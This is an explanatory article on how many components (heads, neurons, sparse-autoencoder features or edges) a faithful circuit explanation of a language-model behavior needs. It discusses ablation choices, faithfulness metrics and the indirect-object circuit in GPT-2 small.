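# Measuring how many components a faithful account of a model behavior needs

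## The question and the basic tools

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal parts of a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Much of the work concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text, and it usually covers one behavior at a time, such as completing a sum or choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can switch off separately. The question is how large k must be for the model to still show the behavior when the researcher switches off all but k components.

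The answer is more a curve than a single number, because a behavior can partly survive when components are switched off. The curve depends on the kind of component, the prompts and the method used to switch components off.

### Why the number matters

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) identify two assumptions behind the field: that an algorithm simpler than the network can explain its behavior, and that a sparse subset of the network runs that algorithm. Counting components tests the second assumption directly. The count also hints at the kind of algorithm, though two well-studied cases suggest opposite conclusions about it.

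One example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as on a clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took apart small networks that had learned this task and recovered the whole procedure. The networks turn each number into an angle, so that adding becomes rotation around a circle. They combine the angles using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and they need no separate step for the remainder because a full turn returns to the starting point. These networks use only three to eight frequencies (rates at which the angle grows with the number), according to a review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). With p = 100, the same few frequencies would account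 for all 10,000 entries in the addition table.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons in Llama 3 8B, an open general-purpose language model from Meta, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the operands or the result. Each neuron has a weak effect, but together they give 158 the highest score. They call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a general algorithm or a memorized table.

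A compact algorithm should need few components, and the same ones on every prompt. A bag of heuristics should need many, since each rule covers only some of the inputs, and the count should rise as the prompts become more varied. These predictions can fail in both directions. A whole layer of neurons can count as one component and still hold thousands of narrow rules, and a compact algorithm can seem to need many components when it is described in the wrong units. For example, earlier analyses of modular multiplication found all frequencies in use, which suggested a much more complicated algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this apparent complexity to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Under the transform suited to multiplication, the network's representation of numbers is sparse, and the algorithm is addition performed on discrete logarithms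 (the exponents that turn a fixed base into each number).

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. If a behavior needs nearly every component, a list of those components is close to a copy of the network and teaches the reader little. Researchers hope for a shorter description, whether they measure its length in components or in bits.

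### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information to one another through it.

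Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. A head reads from the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens, weights them by a pattern it computes from their contents, and writes the result into the current token's stream. A head "attends" to the tokens it gives large weights. The MLP works on one token at a time. It computes a large set of intermediate values, called neurons, and adds a combination of them to the stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

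The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, which makes the counting possible. A researcher can replace one head's output without changing the others in that layer. Later layers take the altered sum as input, however, so the change can spread.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Every component can feed every later one through the residual stream. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 of these connections, which are called edges.

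### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its activity with a value that carries no information about the prompt, such as zero, an average, or the component's value on a different prompt. Activation patching, a more general operation, copies activity from one run of the model into another.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains patching with two prompts and three runs. The model first processes a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal activity. The model then processes a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and answers "Rome". In the third run, the model processes the target prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activity at one layer and one token with the saved activity from the source run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", the overwritten spot carried enough information about the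 landmark to change the answer. In the paper's demonstration, copying the residual stream at layer 20 from the token "Tower" was enough to cause this shift. That copy includes everything the earlier layers had written there, so it locates the information only coarsely. Patching the output of a single head or neuron can locate it more precisely.

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Both sentences call for the name of a place, so the part of the model that handles this fact has much the same activity in both runs, and copying it changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat this as an advantage because the experimenter can choose which piece of information to vary and hold the others fixed. It also means that the number of components counted always depends on which prompts are compared.

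Researchers patch one component at a time to search for the components that matter. To test a proposed circuit, which is a subset of components with their connections, they patch everything outside it. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, give the example of "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for the verb "are". They save the activity from a run on "The key on the cabinet", then run the plural sentence with the saved activity in place of everything outside the circuit. If the model still ranks "are" above "is", the circuit has produced this result without correct information from the rest of the model.

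### The faithfulness formula

Faithfulness puts a number on "still prefers". Let m be a score for the behavior, for instance the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, averaged over many prompts. Write M for the intact model, C for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ for the model with every component ablated. Then

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

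If a model scores 4.0 intact and 0.4 under full ablation, the behavior accounts for 3.6 points. A circuit of ten heads that scores 2.2 has a faithfulness of (2.2 − 0.4) / 3.6 = 0.5, and a circuit of twenty heads that scores 3.64 has a faithfulness of (3.64 − 0.4) / 3.6 = 0.9. These two values are points on a faithfulness curve.

Subtracting the fully ablated model's score removes the part of the performance that doesn't depend on the circuit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that when components are replaced by their averages, the fully ablated model still has general information about the task and lacks only the specific input. A faithfulness of 0 therefore means that the circuit scores no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the intact model. Values above 1 are possible because some components work against the right answer,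 and a circuit that omits them can outscore the whole model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, but they note that other researchers have used the plain difference between m(M) and m(C), so "faithfulness" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated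 one. The average over 100,000 examples was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the repeated one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of examples.

A simple procedure for solving the task is to find all the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had already found. They found 26 heads that carry out roughly this procedure.

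| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about a name to the token just after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
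| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push down the name they attend to, which lowers the score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if a researcher ablates the name movers |

(The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference's website gives 28 heads.)

The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. But each head matters only at particular tokens, and if we count pairs of head and token position, the circuit is 1.1% of the total. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads are sufficient only when the MLPs are also running.

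The paper proposed three criteria for judging such a circuit. One of them, faithfulness, was the difference between the full model's score and the circuit's. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 3.10, a difference of 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score. This percentage assumes that the fully ablated model scores zero. If it had scored 0.5, for example, the formula above would give (3.10 − 0.5) / (3.56 − 0.5), or 85%.

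A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behavior. If a model has two identical sub-circuits in parallel, and either can do the job, then one of them alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the remaining scores, which should be close for every K. The scores were close for sets drawn at random and for whole groups from the table. But the circuit failed the hardest test, in which a search picked heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible. The paper reports that this search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score.

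Minimality requires that for each head, there is some set of other heads whose removal makes that head affect the score. All 26 heads passed, but some only barely, with effects of about 1% of the original score.

With the MLPs running, 13 or fewer of the 26 heads are enough for this behavior. Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit that left out the negative and backup name movers and a few of the less clear-cut heads, which leaves 13 by the group sizes above. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, perhaps because it lacks the two heads that push the right answer down. Most of the other heads are in the larger circuit because Wang and colleagues wanted to describe what the model uses, including its backups. Random removals revealed the smaller circuit's incompleteness much more easily than the larger one's. Even in a very small model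 on a very narrow task, the number of heads that suffice differs from the number that take part.

Researchers have continued to use the task as a test bed. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found a similar algorithm in other models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2 small's 117 million. Mueller and colleagues included the task as one of four in their benchmark, and Khadka used it in GPT-2 small in 2026.

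### The order of the measurement

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow common to studies of this kind. Researchers choose a behavior with a dataset and a score, decide how finely to divide the network, then patch away whatever the behavior does not need. Measuring circuit size follows the same order, with some added checks.

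1. Fix the prompts, the score and the kind of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small and reasonable-looking changes of method often shift faithfulness a good deal.
2. Choose the unit to count: heads, MLP layers, neurons, learned features or edges.
3. Give each component an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the behavior, and rank the components by it.
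4. Keep the top k, ablate the rest and compute the faithfulness. Repeat for larger k to draw the curve, and read off the circuit size at a stated level of faithfulness.
5. Ablate the circuit itself and leave the rest of the model running. If the behavior survives, other components can stand in for the circuit.
6. Look for rival circuits. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly.
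7. Widen the set of prompts, or change the model, and measure again.

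## Specifying the behavior, the score and the ablation

Two teams studying the same model on a task with the same name can report different circuit sizes because they chose different prompts, scores, ablation values or rules about which connections stay intact.

### The score

If the vocabulary for the earlier sentence about John and Mary had only the tokens "Mary", "John" and "the", the intact model might give them logits of 6, 2 and 3. A proposed circuit leaves out one component, which adds 4 to the logit of every name in the intact model, so the circuit's logits are 2, −2 and 3.

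| Score | Definition | Intact model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 4 | 4 |
| Probability difference | Probability of "Mary" minus probability of "John" | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | Whether "Mary" has the highest logit | Right | Wrong |
| Task loss | Minus the log of the probability of "Mary" | 0.07 | 1.32 |
| KL divergence | Mismatch with the intact model's whole output distribution | 0 | 1.07 |

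The circuit is perfectly faithful when measured by logit difference, but it does much worse than the model on the other four scores, and its top answer is "the".

A logit difference depends only on components that affect the two answers' logits differently. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. It depends on every component that shifts any token's probability, including those that make the model predict a name at all. A circuit that reproduces the whole distribution must also reproduce the logit difference, because the difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, but a circuit can match the logit difference without matching the distribution. So the smallest circuit that matches the logit difference exactly can't be larger than the smallest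 one that matches the distribution exactly, and it may be much smaller.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. One task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and an answer counted as right only if that token ranked first in the whole vocabulary. The other was subject–verb agreement, where the model only had to rank the correct choice of "is" or "are" above the other. In the largest model, the copying circuits averaged roughly 2,250 edges and the agreement circuits 386. In the smallest, the averages were roughly 410 and 30. Because the tasks differ as well as the scores, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the score.

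Many researchers still prefer the logit difference because it ignores components that raise both answers equally. Its weakness is that a circuit can score higher than the intact model. Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence for their search method partly for this reason, since it is zero when the circuit's output distribution matches the model's and positive otherwise. Their method also performed worse with logit difference.

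KL divergence is hard to compute accurately when two distributions nearly coincide. The standard formulas then compute a tiny number from much larger terms that almost cancel, and rounding errors can be larger than the true value. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that these errors affected 19–59% of edge scores in circuit analyses of GPT-2 models. The errors should matter most for edges with almost no effect, so they could affect where a researcher cuts off a long tail of weak edges.

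### The ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This removes everything the component carries, including information that is the same on every prompt. But zero has no special meaning in the rest of the model, and later layers may receive inputs unlike any in training. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) warns that a high score under zero ablation can be misleading because it can reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that interfere with the answer.

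Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. The average can still be a value the component would not normally produce. For example, the modular addition networks described earlier place numbers around a circle, and the average of those points is the center, where no number lies.

Resampling uses the component's output on another prompt, usually a counterfactual that differs from the original in a chosen way. The replacement is a value the model actually produces, but it can carry specific wrong information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a task where the model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Accuracy was about 33%, the rate for guessing, when every component was mean-ablated, but 0% when every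 component was resampled, because the replacement activity came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and pointed to that sport. The choice of ablation therefore changes the zero point of the faithfulness formula. If the intact model is always right, a circuit with 60% accuracy has a faithfulness of 0.6 against a baseline of 0%, but only 0.4 against a baseline of 33%.

The kind of ablation can also determine whether an edge belongs in the circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Three automatic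 search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model and one other because researchers had tested them with resampling but compared the results with reference circuits that assumed zero ablation. When the reference circuits assumed the same ablation as the tests, all three methods recovered them perfectly.

### The counterfactual prompt

Since patching traces only what differs between two prompts, the choice of counterfactual defines the computation being explained. Heimersheim and Nanda list several counterfactuals for "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". These are three of them, with only the names shown:

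| Counterfactual | Right answer there | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John, named first | The indirect object's name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | John, named second | The indirect object's name only |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the components that handle the names |

None of these traces the components that detect an English sentence or predict that a name comes next, and neither does the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with the same templates and three different names, so the ablated heads still carried whatever those templates have in common. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for a researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that lead the model to output a name, and mean ablation for one who takes it as given that the model outputs a name.

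Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for a first search, because these help isolate what each component tracks. They recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle when confirming it, because components outside the circuit can otherwise keep supplying part of the answer.

The direction of patching can also change how many components a circuit appears to have. In their hypothetical example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If a researcher runs random words through the model and restores activity from the original prompt, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already includes the effect of the head's copying. If the researcher instead runs the original prompt and ablates parts of the model, the head, the neuron and the word embeddings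 all prove necessary.

### How much the ablation matters in practice

Bayat Makou and colleagues found their copying circuits by resampling, and in the four larger models these circuits reached average accuracies of 88–96%. Keeping the same edges but mean-ablating the rest gave accuracies between 14% and 68% across the five models. With zero ablation, accuracy fell to near chance in the models with at least 410 million parameters.

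*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behavior runs through fewer edges, reports a similar problem. On a task of completing Python documentation, circuits selected under resampling, with 64 edges in Gemma-3-1B and 512 in Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00 under mean ablation. A 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well after the change of ablation generally kept most of the model's edges, as one would expect if the problem grows with the amount ablated.

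The type of ablation can also affect rankings. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated GPT-2 small's heads one at a time and tested how well the resulting ranking picked out the backup heads in the indirect object task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation.

Some findings hold when the ablation method changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose worked examples add one to every sum. Ablating a few heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every test prompt, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to the prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) repeated its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions about how much circuits recur across prompts and tasks. Broad claims about which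 components matter seem to depend less on the ablation method than exact circuit sizes do.

No single ablation is best for every purpose. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation and found that it gave much more complete circuits than activation patching. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that also checks claims about what each component in the circuit does. If the claim is that a component only detects even numbers, the test replaces the component's activity on one even number with its activity on another, and the output should stay the same. In the paper's early results, even one of the test's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

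### Whole components or selected edges

If a circuit is a list of edges, a researcher can test it in two ways. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the listed edges and ablates the rest. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge on the list.

A source-level test can leave far more of the model running than the reported circuit size suggests. In GPT-2 small, each component has about 200 outgoing edges on average, so testing a circuit with one edge from each of 20 components would keep around 4,000 edges instead of 20.

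Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the resulting inflation in a study of whether circuits change with the frequency of the words in the prompt. They took the edges shared by the copying circuits for all five word samples and tested them both ways. Measured accuracy was 22 percentage points higher with source-level evaluation in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%.

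The 85-point figure is for a deliberately incomplete circuit on one task. The full copying circuits in the four larger models already kept at least 80% of the intact model's accuracy at edge level, so their scores had much less room for inflation. But the result means that a circuit can pass a source-level test even when it is missing most of the necessary edges.

Source-level scores can be lower than edge-level ones, so the paper's recommendation to treat them as an upper bound isn't always safe. When Miller and colleagues retested the indirect object circuit, ablating individual edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole components, possibly because some of the extra edges removed had been pushing the model away from the right answer. One edge-level version had a median well above 100%. Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit in the form in which it is stated, with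 edge ablation if it is a set of edges and at specific token positions if it names them.

### Averaging over prompts

Average faithfulness can be near 100% even when a circuit makes large errors on individual prompts, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a circuit that recovers 150% of the logit difference on half the prompts and 50% on the other half averages 100%, though it doesn't match the model on any prompt.

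The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the intact model's. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.83, or 88%. Dividing first gives 75%, 75% and 300%, which average to 150%. The third prompt dominates that average because the intact model gives the right answer only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one, which makes the denominator small.

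Miller and colleagues found both problems in the indirect object circuit. The published 87% came from averaging before dividing. Dividing first gave substantially higher figures. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also did systematically better on one order of the names than on the other.

Their wider survey compared seven earlier studies on six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what value to insert, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to ablate inside or outside the circuit. No two studies made the same six choices. The indirect object circuit could score above 100% or below 0%, depending on the method.

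Later work responded mainly by setting these choices in advance. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues assigns each prompt a fixed counterfactual and evaluates circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It also replaces the single faithfulness score with two measures. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards circuits that perform well, and the area between the curve and 1 penalizes any departure from the model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 therefore does better on the first measure and worse on the second. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation outside the circuit and a ratio of averages for faithfulness in all its experiments. Shared rules like these allow fair comparisons between methods, but the circuit sizes still hold only under those rules, as the results in *Circuit Condensation* show.

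### What a reported circuit size should state

- The model, the prompts, and the counterfactual prompts or the dataset behind the averages.
- The score, and whether it compares two answers or covers the whole vocabulary.
- The ablation value and the direction of patching.
- The unit counted, whether token positions count separately, and any parts left running but not counted, such as the MLPs in the indirect object circuit.
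- For a circuit made of edges, whether the test kept only those edges or all the outgoing edges of their source components.
- The faithfulness reached, with its formula, the order of averaging and the spread across prompts.

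## Choosing what to count: heads, neurons, features or edges

A researcher can divide the same transformer into a few dozen large components or billions of small ones. These are the totals for GPT-2 small and for Meta's larger Llama 3.1 8B:

| Unit | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 12 | 32 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Edges between heads and MLPs | 32,491 | about 1.6 million |
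| Individual weights | about 117 million | about 8 billion |

The edge totals are based on three inputs per head. The query and the key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. Learned features have no row because their number depends on the dictionary a researcher trains.

### Heads and layers

Heads are few enough that a researcher can ablate them one at a time and try to give each a role, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect object task. But each head can be complex. A head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers at every token before it writes to the residual stream, and those numbers can carry different information on different prompts. The roles in the indirect object circuit describe only what the heads do on that task.

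Counting whole MLP layers hides much more detail. Three of Llama 3.1 8B's MLP layers contain 43,008 neurons, and a count of three layers doesn't show whether the behavior needs all of those neurons or twenty.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's MLP has 14,336 neurons. It multiplies their activations by the down-projection matrix to get the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed vector of 4,096 numbers.

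Some papers also use "neuron" for any number in the model's internal vectors, including the 4,096 numbers in the MLP's output. "Output coordinate" is a clearer name for the MLP's output numbers.

Counting neurons instead of output coordinates can greatly change the result. Suppose only one neuron in a layer matters for a behavior. Its fixed vector probably has nonzero entries in nearly all 4,096 output coordinates, so a researcher who counts neurons needs one unit, while a researcher who counts output coordinates may need thousands. Individual neurons are also more likely to be meaningful, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden activation separately, which can lead training to align useful distinctions with single neurons. The MLP doesn't apply such a function to its output coordinates.

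### Features and the cost of the dictionary

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons looked hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activation vector x as a sum of learned directions:

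x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a feature's fixed direction, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero on any given input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary does not reproduce.

Marks and colleagues tested in 2024 whether features give smaller circuits than the model's own coordinates. They used Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject:

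| Structure | Prompt | Right verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

The counterfactual prompt switches the subject between singular and plural. Fewer than 100 nodes (features and error terms, at particular tokens) recovered most of the model's performance. When the nodes were coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream instead of features, the same method needed about 1,500 to recover half. Ablating a few nodes of the feature circuits removed the model's ability to do the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of coordinates.

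The count of 100 understates the circuit's complexity in several ways. The dictionaries missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and Marks and colleagues let the circuits include the error terms as nodes. An error node counts as one, like a feature, but it is an uninterpreted vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison with single coordinates unfair, so they also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream's errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could score. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

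They also measured faithfulness from layer 2 onward, because early components tend to handle specific words and the test sentences used different words from those used to find the circuit. The count therefore excludes the earliest layers.

A list of 100 features is a short explanation only for someone who already has the dictionary, which is the largest item left out of the count. Marks and colleagues trained one dictionary for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, 18 in total. Each had 32,768 features, 64 times the number of coordinates in the vector it rewrote. Each feature has an input and an output vector of 512 numbers, so the dictionaries contain about 600 million learned numbers, while the model itself has only 70 million.

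Even when built from features, circuits small enough to read were incomplete. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the cutoff until they had few enough nodes to label by hand. The remaining 86 nodes formed a sensible procedure, in which some detect the subject's number, some detect the start of the clause, and some promote singular or plural verbs. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so the finding that under 100 nodes account for most of the performance can't hold equally well for every structure.

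### Circuits of about 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used MLP output coordinates as the baseline. They repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 prompt pairs per structure to find the circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it. The score was the logit difference between the two verb forms. The feature dictionaries came from an existing public set and had eight times as many features as coordinates. Error terms could again enter the circuit.

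When components were ranked with integrated gradients, a common attribution method, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than feature circuits. Ranking with RelP, another attribution method, closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The earlier advantage of features therefore came partly from the baseline they were compared with and partly from how researchers ranked components.

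The result holds up reasonably well when the setup changes. Circuits of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates in Gemma 2 2B, and substantially smaller in Gemma 2 9B. In the 2B model, dictionaries with 65,000 features gave circuits of about the same size as dictionaries with 16,000. Neurons also did best when the researchers ranked components without counterfactual prompts. However, all these tests used the same four sentence structures.

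Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two nodes. "The secretaries near the cars" is six tokens, including a start marker, which gives about 2.75 million candidate nodes. The circuit keeps fewer than 0.01% of them. But the test ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention heads that carry whether the noun is singular or plural to the end of the sentence kept running but were not counted, like the MLPs in the indirect object circuit.

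A single neuron also contains many weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has two input vectors and one output vector, for a total of 12,288 weights, so 200 neurons contain about 2.5 million.

Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. At the subject noun, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural. At the last word, they were in late layers and tracked the form of the coming verb. One middle-layer neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages. The automatic labels were less helpful. One neuron's label for its negative activations began "direct references to objects or concepts", but the researchers interpreted the examples as showing that these activations mark plural subjects in English, such as "they".

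They also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital. The 23 neurons are easy to follow as an explanation, but the researchers chose them by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

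### The 2026 return to neurons

A neuron circuit as small as a feature circuit is an advantage only if people can understand the neurons. Several groups argued in late 2026 that people mostly can.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

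In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B's chat version fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron raises the score of "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

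Whether this neuron has a single meaning depends on the test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several criteria in current use, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays one causal role, and notes that the same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron seems to be an example. Causal role matters more for a circuit count, because ablation removes what a neuron contributes regardless of why it fired.

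A model behavior can depend on many neurons even when each one is interpretable on its own. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, measured how many neurons matter at once in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that the experiment left one expert untouched because it runs on every token. Including that shared expert more than doubles the share of active neurons kept under the same rule, from the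 7.8% implied by the original figure to about 18%, though the model is still sparse by this measure.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to treat neurons differently from the residual stream. Superposition lets a vector store more features than it has coordinates by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. The paper argues that the residual stream needs superposition much more than the neurons do, and that using it everywhere would create too much interference. The hundredfold gap between neurons and output coordinates fits this view but isn't strong evidence for it, because the down-projection would spread even a neuron that represented a single feature over thousands of output coordinates.

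Other results are mixed. Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than ordinary coordinates for locating specific concepts inside a model, such as the carried digit in an addition. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). Neurons now look like a sensible first choice for recent language models, and any feature circuit should at least come with a neuron circuit for comparison.

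### Edges and individual weights

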